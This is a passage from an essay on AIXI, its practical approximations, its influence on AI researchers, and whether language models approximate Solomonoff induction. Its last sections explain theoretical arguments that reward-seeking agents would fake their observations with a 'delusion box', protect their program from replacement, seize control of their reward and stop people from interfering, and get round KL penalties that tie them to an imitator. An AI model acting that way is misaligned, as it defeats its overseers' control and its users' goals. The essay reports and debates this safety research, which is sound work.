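MC-AIXI needed a lot of experience to learn even small games. It took half a million moves to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and five million cycles to master a form of poker with three cards. But it matched or beat two other general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems.

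Pac-Man was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. Instead of seeing the screen, the agent received 16 bits per move describing nearby walls, food it could see or smell, ghosts in its line of sight, and whether it had eaten a power pill. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each move used 26 bits for the action, observation and reward. With the basic memory setting of 96 bits, the agent could remember fewer than four moves, which isn't enough to learn a map of the maze.

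These results are now dated. Even in 2010, the group thought it unrealistic to expect its program to handle real images or sound, because a tree that could predict them would need too much experience.

### Successors from 2022 to 2026

Later researchers mostly tried to widen the class of models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets the trees branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, such as whether the infection rate has been rising, instead of only on recent bits. The main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people, or quarantine some people, and it saw only test results. The researchers generated 1,489 questions and used a separate procedure to choose among them.

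The agent learned to end the epidemic. In one experiment, it quarantined people at almost every step. In another, with better vaccines, it vaccinated at almost every step, although more than two doses per person had no further effect. It did better than two older tree-based methods, which didn't improve on this task. The researchers didn't compare it with a neural network, and they gave up some of AIXI's generality by supplying the agent with questions designed for epidemics.

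Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote that, twenty years after Hutter introduced AIXI, building a good practical approximation was still an open problem. This is more cautious than the claim in the MC-AIXI paper, although Kee Siong Ng co-wrote both. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) extended the agent so that people could add new questions while it was running, and described the 2022 version as the best approximation so far.

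All these agents learn to predict the world and then search through possible futures. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free: the agent directly learns how much reward each action tends to lead to. Self-AIXI moved partly toward this approach by predicting its own actions, but it still needs a model of its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likens this self-prediction to temporal-difference learning, a standard way to improve estimates of reward step by step.

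Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed that model too. Their agent, AIQI, uses a mixture of hypotheses to predict how much reward it will collect over the next several steps if it takes a given action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small share of actions chosen at random. If it predicts rewards over 12 steps, it has to wait 12 steps to check each prediction. It therefore uses at least 12 predictors in turn, so that each one receives the results of its earlier predictions before it makes another.

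They proved that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible from its current position. If the margin is less than a quarter of the maximum, neither AIXI nor any other agent that never acts at random can always do this. But the proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct one about its own future rewards. The known way to ensure this uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices from the repair of AIXI described earlier.

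AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from somebody else's actions. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for pressing button A at every step of a round, 0.2 for starting with any other button, and 0 for starting with A and then switching. The agent has watched a player who starts with A but completes the sequence only one time in ten. AIXI could work out that pressing A throughout gives a reward of 1. AIQI learns only that starting with A has yielded 0.1 on average, so it usually starts with another button and gets 0.2.

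Kim and Lee built a version of AIQI with context-tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each test eight times, for 100,000 steps with AIQI and 10,000 with MC-AIXI. For the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three because it doesn't search. But they had cut MC-AIXI's search on the grid from 500 samples per move in the original experiments to 40, to keep the running time manageable. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with far more computation.

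Some recent work in this line is purely theoretical. For example, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves which guarantees remain when an agent plans with an imperfect learned predictor, such as a neural network.

The programs derived directly from AIXI are therefore far behind current AI systems. In 2026, the newest of them played three-card poker. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists some of what other AI systems had done by then, including porting a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. Kim and Lee were mainly interested in their theorem, and small games are a reasonable way to illustrate one. But after about 17 years of work, nobody has shown that this approach can produce a competitive system.

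### What builders of modern AI say about the theory

The theory could still have influenced AI indirectly, through people who studied it and went on to build other systems. They might have learned a method from it, or a sense of what to aim for. Or it might only have attracted able people who then worked on something else.

Jan Leike has given the most useful first-hand account. He wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter, then joined DeepMind, and a later 80,000 Hours interview introduced him as OpenAI's head of alignment. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said AIXI had seemed a great starting point in 2012, when it wasn't clear how anyone would build AGI. He still found it helpful for picturing an advanced agent as something that learns a model and uses it to plan. He also thought it proved that the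 reinforcement learning problem has a solution, for anyone who believes that reinforcement learning is the right way to describe AGI.

Leike said his mistake had been getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing papers but "don't transfer as much in the analogy". He changed direction after DeepMind's Atari-playing program and AlphaGo convinced him that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, was promising. There was very little theory about such systems, and it suggested that they shouldn't work, but researchers could make steady progress on safety through experiments.

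So Leike credits AIXI with only a general direction. His later work was on reward modeling, in which people judge an agent's behavior and a second program learns from their judgments what to reward. AIXI's formula takes the reward as given, so it doesn't help with learning what to reward. With four others, Leike and Shane Legg, another of Hutter's former students, wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. AI companies later used this approach to train chatbots. This is good evidence that people who had studied AIXI did important work, but the method did not come from AIXI.

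Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, is a weaker example. The Decoder reports that in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he returned to a 2016 idea of using compression to explain why neural networks can learn from unlabelled data. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of the talk, results at OpenAI from around 2016 shaped his thinking. The idea is close to Solomonoff's and Kolmogorov's work from the 1960s, and it leaves out the rewards and planning that Hutter added. It therefore supports the value of the older theory more than that of AIXI.

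Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and became its chief scientist, is harder to classify. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI to see how people reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers" and he valued people who could think beyond existing technology. This suggests that an interest in AGI helped bring DeepMind's researchers together. AIXI was one of the few academic subjects someone with this interest could study then, but a person can take AGI seriously without AIXI.

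Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. It gives four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up, new paradigms, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves itself. None of these is a plan to approximate AIXI's formula directly. The paper says only that the theory provides "some formal grounding" for its subject. This modest claim, from a group that includes AIXI's inventor, fits Leike's view that the theory is mainly useful for thinking about where AI is heading.

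### What people would have built without it

MC-AIXI would probably not exist without AIXI, but researchers would probably have built something similar. Context-tree weighting and UCT already existed, and neither came from Hutter's theory. Active-LZ had combined another compression method with planning, and its designers had proved that it eventually behaves optimally in environments with a limited memory. AIXI gave Veness and his colleagues a reason to combine context-tree weighting with UCT and a way to explain why the result should work.

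One method from this research entered mainstream AI. Veness, Marc Bellemare and others spent several years developing better versions of context trees. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind used one of these context trees to estimate how unfamiliar each screen was to a neural network playing Atari games, and gave the network extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare, their agent had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with 2 for an agent without the extra reward. A year later, DeepMind researchers got better results by using a neural network instead of the context trees.

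The systems that changed Leike's mind had other origins. DeepMind's Atari program combined neural networks with Q-learning, a model-free method from 1989. Veness, Legg and David Silver, who had also worked on MC-AIXI, were among its authors. AlphaGo's tree search came from earlier Go programs, which MC-AIXI had also drawn on. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, looks more like AIXI because it learns a model and searches with it. But its model predicts only what the search needs, such as rewards and promising moves, and not observations, whereas AIXI's approach is to first predict everything as accurately as possible.

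It is harder to know what Leike and Legg would have done without AIXI. Leike was already interested in AGI and its safety when he came across AIXI, and Legg had worked at Goertzel's AI company before he became Hutter's student, so both might have gone into the field anyway. But after finishing his thesis, Legg joined a research unit in London, where he met Demis Hassabis, with whom he co-founded DeepMind. If Legg had studied something else, DeepMind might not have existed in the same form. AIXI may therefore have had a large effect on AI through Legg's career, even if its theorems contributed almost nothing to the systems DeepMind built.

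## Whether language models approximate the ideal

Hutter's theorems might describe language models even though the companies that build them didn't set out to approximate AIXI. A theorem about Solomonoff induction applies to anything that predicts in nearly the same way. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. If better models come closer and closer to Solomonoff's predictor, designers can use the theory to work out what future models will be like.

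Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) think there is some evidence that language models approximate the ideal. Their paper, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, begins with the older puzzle of why learning from data works at all.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose an unknown rule takes each whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. You have seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0?

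Suppose a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and you have seen it leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would say 0 stays 0, but one of these rules adds $(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ to $x$ and takes the remainder after dividing by 19, which turns 0 into 9. This is a No Free Lunch result, like the one Hibbard proved for the Legg-Hutter measure.

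Statisticians usually respond by choosing from a small set of candidate rules, because a small set is unlikely to contain one that fits the data by luck. But statistical theory doesn't determine which small set to use. The straight lines form a set of 361 rules, and so do the cubics that begin with $x^3 - 4x^2$, which include the strange rule.

The past success of simple rules doesn't justify preferring them either, because the list of past problems is itself a sequence that somebody has to extrapolate, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and his co-authors illustrate this with evolution. They imagine a population in which every possible rule is equally common, and a creature survives each day only if its rule gives the right output. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors do no better than chance on 0. Doing better requires favoring some rules over others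 before any data arrive.

### The theorem

Solomonoff favors short programs, but which programs are short depends on the universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues try to get around this with an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who judges a method only against rivals that people could use. They define an "information vantage point" as everything the learner can already look up. With an internet connection, a one-line command fetches *Hamlet*, so the play is accessible despite its length, while next year's football results are inaccessible even though they are much shorter. Formally, the universal machine gets an extra tape $q$ holding all the accessible information, and a program counts as short if it is short on that machine.

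They score predictors by log loss. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to what actually happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and certainty costs nothing. The theorem is

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le \mathrm{MI}^q(p:x) + c$$

Here $x$ is the data, $M^q$ is Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, and $\mu_p$ is a competing predictor that runs the program $p$. The left side measures how much better $\mu_p$ predicts the data than $M^q$ does. $\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that Solomonoff's predictor would save on the data if it also had access to $p$, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine.

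If the results of 100 football matches look like coin flips to anyone without inside information, Solomonoff's predictor can't do better than assign probability 1/2 to each, so it loses about 100 bits. A rival whose code contains 30 of the results loses nothing on those and 70 bits on the rest. It leads by 30 bits, which is the amount of information about the results that somebody put into its code. If the code also contains an encyclopedia that doesn't mention the matches, the lead is still 30 bits. A weaker bound, close to the older theorems, would allow a lead as large as the full length of the rival's program, including the encyclopedia. If somebody copies the 30 results onto the tape $q$, the lead shrinks to the few bits needed to locate them.

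A second theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to generate such information from nothing, even if it uses random numbers. An engineer therefore can't invent a rival with a large lead unless she has relevant information, which she could also put on the tape.

The theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative would have predicted much better, but the predictions can still be poor. Losing 100 bits on 100 matches, for example, is no better than guessing. This guarantee is more modest than the claim that the world is simple, and easier to defend. The theorem also makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, since any language or software the learner has can go on the tape.

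But the theorem is about an uncomputable predictor. One could put a language model's own weights on the tape, and Solomonoff's predictor would then lose at most a few bits more than the model, but a designer needs to know how many more bits the model loses than the predictor. The authors also suggest using the predictor to judge whether an error comes from the data or the algorithm. For example, image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the background. If Solomonoff's predictor would learn the same trick from the same pictures, then the pictures are at fault and a better algorithm won't help. This distinction is useful, but nobody can run the predictor to find out which case they are in.

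The evidence about real systems therefore has to come from elsewhere, and the paper calls it preliminary. It cites work by Mingard and others which suggests that neural networks favor simple functions even before training. It also cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute something a much narrower network could compute. A random search for settings that fit the data will therefore tend to find one of these. A narrow network isn't the same as a short program, because a program can repeat one step a million times while a simple network performs each of its steps once. Language models that write out their reasoning get closer to running arbitrary programs. It is still unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs and whether it survives the way engineers train networks in practice.

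### Networks trained on random programs

A more direct approach is to train a network on the kind of data that Solomonoff's theory assumes. If every training sequence is the output of a random program, the best possible predictor is Solomonoff's, apart from limits on program length and running time. A large enough network, trained perfectly, would reproduce it.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

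Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat an estimate of Solomonoff's loss. The researchers calculated this estimate from the program behind each sequence, after removing its redundant instructions. Solomonoff's true loss could be far lower, because his predictor adds up every program that fits a sequence and the estimate counts only one. A cleaner test used sequences for which context-tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI, is provably the best predictor. Large transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on such sequences matched it almost exactly.

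The networks trained on random programs did less well on anything new. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, this training made the transformers only slightly more accurate. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols also did badly on sequences of 1,024, both in the context tree tests and on the algorithmic tasks, whereas a predictor that had found the program behind a sequence could keep running it to predict the later symbols.

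### What a small error can hide

No real network reaches the optimum, so we need to know how much worse a near-optimal network predicts. Li and Teng (2026) proved bounds on this extra error in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a network's total log loss on the training distribution is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal, its extra squared error is at most about $0.69\,\eta$, averaged over environments in proportion to their training weights. In a single environment of weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as a multiple of $\eta/w$.

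For example, let $\eta$ be 0.01, and take an environment that produces one fixed sequence and has a weight of $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Suppose the opening of that sequence is about as rare in the training data, and suppose we damage the ideal predictor so that it guesses at random after that opening. Each damaged prediction adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening comes up only about once in a billion sequences, so the damage can continue for more than ten million predictions before the average loss rises by 0.01 bits. In that environment, the damaged predictor's total squared error is over five million, compared with at most about 21 for the ideal predictor.

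Good average scores therefore don't show that a model has Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable environment. This fits the familiar experience of models doing very well on benchmarks and then failing on something unusual. Li and Teng suggest that designers who care about a rare kind of task should give it a larger share of the training data. Raising that share from a thousandth to a tenth makes the part of their bound that comes from imperfect training a hundred times smaller, provided the network fits the new mixture as well as the old one. The same argument gives some support to Grau-Moya and colleagues' earlier suggestion to mix program-generated data with ordinary data.

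### Does program-generated data help practical models?

Experiments since 2024 have produced mixed evidence. Peter Bloem reported in 2025 that a model trained only on the output of random computations got better at predicting real data as it grew, and could learn faster when later trained on real data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had a second network choose the programs instead. This second network earned a reward when a program's output pushed the first network in the direction it had recently been learning. The researchers trained on up to 34 billion tokens and used no natural data except to choose settings such as the learning rate.

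They then tested the first network on text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation, at rates similar to those of networks trained directly on such data. It also learned new tasks from examples in its input, reaching nearly 100 per cent accuracy at reversing strings.

The most interesting result for Hutter's theory comes from repeating the experiment with programs drawn at random, with shorter ones more likely, as in Solomonoff's mixture. The network progressed much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples. A search of 164 million random programs found none that produced a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence, while the self-play system found all four kinds within its first 512 rounds. Solomonoff's mixture gives every program some weight, but with a realistic amount of computation, most of that weight goes to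 programs that teach a network very little. The network's progress depended mostly on choosing the programs well, and the theory gives no rule for doing that.

Networks trained on artificial grammars, a specialised source of data, also did better than those trained through self-play on text and computer code, though worse on images and sound. All of these networks had fewer than 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny for a language model. Cowsik and colleagues don't propose to replace natural data, since no amount of computation will reveal facts about a particular world.

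*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu et al., 2025) tested artificial data at a more practical scale. A model with a billion parameters was trained on formal languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets, and then on ordinary text. It reached the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text, using about a third less text. Artificial data can therefore reduce the amount of real text a model needs. But the researchers chose these languages because they resemble the structure of human language, so the result is better evidence for well-chosen artificial data than for a universal mixture.

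### Language models as compressors

The other evidence comes from models already trained on text. Any predictor can be used to compress data, because arithmetic coding, a standard method, stores each symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the predictor assigned to it. A symbol predicted with probability 15/16 takes about a tenth of a bit. A model's total log loss in bits is therefore about the size of the compressed file.

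In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues, again including Hutter, used DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to compress several kinds of data. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it reduced image patches to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. The results suggested that Chinchilla had learned something more general than the statistics of English.

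These figures leave out the size of the model itself. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, or about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while each test set was about one gigabyte. Chinchilla would lose badly under the rules of Hutter's compression prize, which include the size of the program that unpacks the file. On the newer theory, one could treat the model as already on the tape and count only the extra bits. That is a fair measure of how well the model predicts now, but it leaves out the bits needed to store everything the model learned in training.

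In 2024 Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public language models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed new text. This links compression to ability, but whether it is evidence of Solomonoff induction is a separate question.

### The objection that they are only statistical

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, say that language models do not approximate Solomonoff induction. They point out that log loss is lowest when a model exactly matches the distribution of its training data. That objective does not list programs or give shorter ones more weight. Extra computation brings the model closer to the training distribution but does not change that distribution. People can change it by filtering the data or adding the output of random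 programs, but then the credit belongs to whoever chose the data.

They also consider compression a weak test. The method behind old file formats such as GIF finds repeated strings and stores them once. It favors simple files in a sense, but it doesn't search for the program that produced them.

Zenil and colleagues mainly dispute the claim by Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, that training a language model amounts to approximating Solomonoff's weights. A language model plus a compressed file is a program that prints the original text. Better prediction makes the file smaller and the program shorter, so the program contributes more to Solomonoff's sum for that text. Zenil and colleagues accept this but reply that the sum also includes every other program that prints the text, so one term can grow and still be a negligible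 part of the total. In a later version of their paper, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that their part of the sum is close to the whole.

The argument from log loss is correct, but it leaves the opposing case largely intact because it describes a model with unlimited data. With limited data, vast numbers of functions fit equally well, as in the puzzle with 19 numbers, and log loss doesn't distinguish between them. The network's design and training procedure determine which one the network learns, and Ebtekar and his co-authors expect the bias towards short programs to come from these. They even agree that program-generated data can't fully explain why a network does well on new inputs. A designer who wants to know whether a theorem describes a trained system doesn't have to settle whether any match comes from the loss, the data or the architecture.

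Zenil and colleagues therefore also tested 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. They defined 177,591 simple rules for producing sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, gave shorter rules more weight, and calculated the exact mixture. They then measured each model's loss in predicting the next digit and compared it with that of a method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. If a mixture gives this counting method a weight of 1/10, its total loss can never exceed the method's by more than 3.32 bits. After 24 digits of the sequence on which each model did worst by comparison, the excess was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. Giving all three digits equal probability at every step would produce a total loss of only 38 bits, so some models gave high probabilities to the wrong digits.

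These figures don't rule out Solomonoff induction, because the limit of 3.32 bits comes from the weight of 1/10 that the researchers chose. Solomonoff's own mixture gives the counting method a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program. If that program takes 10 bits, the mixture can fall about 10 bits behind the counting method. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled 7 to 13 bits behind, as such a mixture might. A second test found that most of the models weren't any mixture of the 177,591 rules. Solomonoff's predictor would fail that test too, because it also includes all the other programs.

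Three other models are more of a problem for the Solomonoff view, because they kept falling further behind over the 256 digits. Larger models also didn't clearly come closer to the mixture. On a scale where 0 means that a model's losses depend on rule length as the mixture's do and 1 means that they ignore it, one family improved from 1.42 to 0.08 as its models got larger, while another got worse, from 0.70 to 1.63. When the researchers put a space after each digit, much of the first family's improvement disappeared. Since such a small change in formatting can alter the result this much, the test isn't yet a reliable measure of how a model reasons.

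The models also had to give probabilities for the next digit without first writing out any reasoning. Zenil and colleagues say that the newest frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical because they also build and use explicit symbolic models. They consider such systems better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of induction. This narrows the dispute considerably, because these are the systems designers most want to understand.

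### A test that would separate the two views

Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that a statistical compressor shrinks by the same amount but that come from programs of different lengths. For example, a sequence can start with 20 random bits, not all zeros, after which each bit is 1 if the bits 3 and 20 places before it differ, and 0 if they match. The sequence doesn't repeat for more than a million bits. In the first 10,000, no block of 20 bits occurs twice, and shorter blocks are about as common as they would be in coin flips.

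A predictor that works by counting recent patterns would lose about one bit per symbol, or 10,000 bits in all. Solomonoff's predictor would lose 20 bits on the random start, perhaps a few dozen more while learning the rule, and then almost nothing. If a language model's loss fell to near zero on many new rules like this, and its total loss rose with the length of the shortest program, it would be hard to call the model a statistical compressor. If its loss stayed near one bit per symbol, the theorems about Solomonoff induction would be a poor guide to its behavior.

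The rules that generate the test sequences must be quick to compute and new, so that the model can't have memorised them. Good encryption software also produces long sequences from short programs, but no feasible predictor can find the pattern in them, so a model's failure to predict them would not be evidence about its bias. The testers should also run the models with and without written reasoning and code execution. A model that discovers the rule by writing and testing small programs would be doing a limited version of what Solomonoff described, even if its immediate guesses were purely statistical.

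In a small experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several methods 16 bits from each of 48 hidden rules and had them predict the next 64. A mixture of all the candidate programs that fit the bits got 75 per cent right when it weighted them equally, but only 65 per cent when it favored shorter ones. A small transformer got 54 per cent, but it had trained only on those 16 bits, so its score is weak evidence about language models. The mixture results are awkward for both sides, because searching through programs helped but Solomonoff's preference for short ones made the predictions worse.

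### Prediction is only half of AIXI

Even a perfect copy of Solomonoff's predictor wouldn't be AIXI, which also has to choose actions. The theorem about rival predictors applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge by giving, say, 0.6 to one outcome and 0.4 to the other. An agent can't split an action this way. Ebtekar and his co-authors show that if Solomonoff's predictor had to name the next bit outright, it would be wrong every time on some sequence. On the same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time, though neither contains any information about the data. No program could generate that sequence, so it may never arise in practice, but it shows that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to outright guesses.

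Planning also worsens the weakness that Li and Teng found. Their reassuring result covers environments drawn in the same proportions as the training data. A planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some of these will lead to unusual situations where the predictor is badly wrong. Accurate prediction wouldn't guarantee good choices either, as the agent with the dogmatic prior shows. If language models approximate Solomonoff induction, Hutter's results about prediction apply to them. His results about agents would apply only if the models also had a planner and a goal, and whether training gives them anything like AIXI's pursuit of reward is a separate question.

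## Whether the theory predicts how trained agents misbehave

If training gives an AI model something like AIXI's pursuit of reward, the theory predicts that a capable enough agent will take control of its own reward. AIXI maximises a number it receives as input, so any way of raising that number counts as success, including ways its users would hate. *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early informal version of this argument. AI models now often cheat on the tests that developers use to train and evaluate them, which seems to fit the theory. But people who had never heard of AIXI also expected AI systems to exploit badly chosen goals, so the theory deserves credit only for what it adds to that expectation.

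### Agents that can fake what they see

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave the argument a mathematical form. They imagined a "delusion box" that all of an agent's observations pass through. The agent can program the box to change those observations. They asked what four agents modeled on AIXI would do once the agents had good evidence that the box existed.

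- An agent that seeks reward programs the box to give it the maximum reward forever.
- An agent with a fixed goal programs the box to show it whatever would count as reaching the goal, if that is quicker than actually reaching it.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box produce something easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing.

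Let $P$ be the probability the reward-seeking agent gives to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it could earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle, and ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Raising the honest reward might delay the agent's use of the box, but won't prevent it unless honest work already earns the maximum.

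Ring and Orseau next made the agent's own program part of the world, so that the world could change it. In a simplified case, the only danger is that something replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that sets its own reward to zero. The original agent gets full reward from the box, so it can lose reward only by being replaced. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its program intact.

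They called these results "statements" supported by "arguments". The one about reward is almost immediate, because an agent that wants the highest reward and knows it can set the reward itself will do so. This leaves unexplained why a trained agent would want the reward rather than the thing it was supposed to stand for. Their preferred alternative, the knowledge-seeking agent, avoids the box but has no particular reason to do anything useful for people.

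Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent should score its model of the world instead of its observations. People can refuse a drug because they judge the future by what they care about now, such as their health and relationships. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard pointed out that agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. The designer must still specify what makes a modeled world good, which is hard. Rewards are attractive largely because they let designers avoid this.

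### How an agent could learn to want the reward itself

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne tried to explain how an agent could end up seeking the reward itself, even if its designers measured exactly what they wanted. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

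The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit all the agent's experience, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. But the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and the agent will discard the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

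The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it knows when information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an agent with many possible actions couldn't achieve something, it probably can. Here, that means taking lasting control of its reward.
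6. It would probably beat less capable opponents, such as people, in a contest for that control.

An invented example shows how the third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle. Holding up a paper with a 1 on it earns 1 per cycle if the camera hypothesis is right, but nothing if the box hypothesis is right, because the agent has stopped working. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$ should try the paper if it has more than $1.5(1-p)/p$ cycles left. It needs 149 cycles if $p$ is 1 per cent, and about 1.5 million if $p$ is one in a million. This is the same trade-off as trying the right button in the earlier example.

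A chess program would probably have a very strong bias of this kind, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may not find the test worthwhile, and Cohen's earlier agent in a sealed room was meant to avoid the fifth assumption. Designers can therefore see which features could invalidate the argument, which they couldn't learn from a general warning about greedy machines.

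In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen supposed that people run dangerously advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem. He gave only a 10 per cent chance that every one of these agents would, by luck, violate at least one of the assumptions, and he called that figure optimistic. The figure is a personal judgment, and other researchers dispute the inference that an agent which notices where its reward comes from will want that reward.

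The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training uses reward to select and change behavior, and that this needn't produce an agent that wants reward. Cohen replied with a hypothetical agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out in the first few attempts what earns points and then pursue that. Cohen thinks an agent that has learned this strategy would use it elsewhere.

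A commenter on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* replied with the example of a monk who can predict that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but still refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen had argued in the essay that people are a poor guide here, because evolution gave them drives that don't come from reward learning. That is a fair point about people, but it also applies to language models, which learn most of what they know from predicting text before anybody rewards them. Cohen's video game examples show that a good general learner must be able to pursue an unfamiliar score, but they don't show whether it would do so everywhere.

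### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

Developers often train a model to imitate human text and then train it further with rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from the imitator. They hope that an agent that stays close to an imitator of people won't do anything people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio, Hutter and Stuart Russell, uses Solomonoff induction to show how this can fail. Of all the work based on AIXI, this comes closest to current practice.

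The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the trained agent and not the imitator had chosen the actions. If the agent always takes an action to which the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits. If the agent has any chance of taking an action to which the imitator assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

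The imitator, however, only approximates the human. Suppose the human would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 per cent. If an agent also takes the action 1 per cent of the time, its distance from the imitator is zero, but its distance from the human is infinite.

The main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this when something unprecedented happens. Take any goal $U$ and any event $E$ that hasn't happened before. Once $E$ occurs, some policy comes as close as you like to the best possible score on $U$, with a KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

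$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

The first two terms are the Kolmogorov complexities of the goal and the event. The third involves the product of $v$, the score the policy aims for, and $\xi$, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The policy needs this product for its search, and aiming for a slightly lower score can make the product simpler. The constant $d$ is small and covers the rest of the program.

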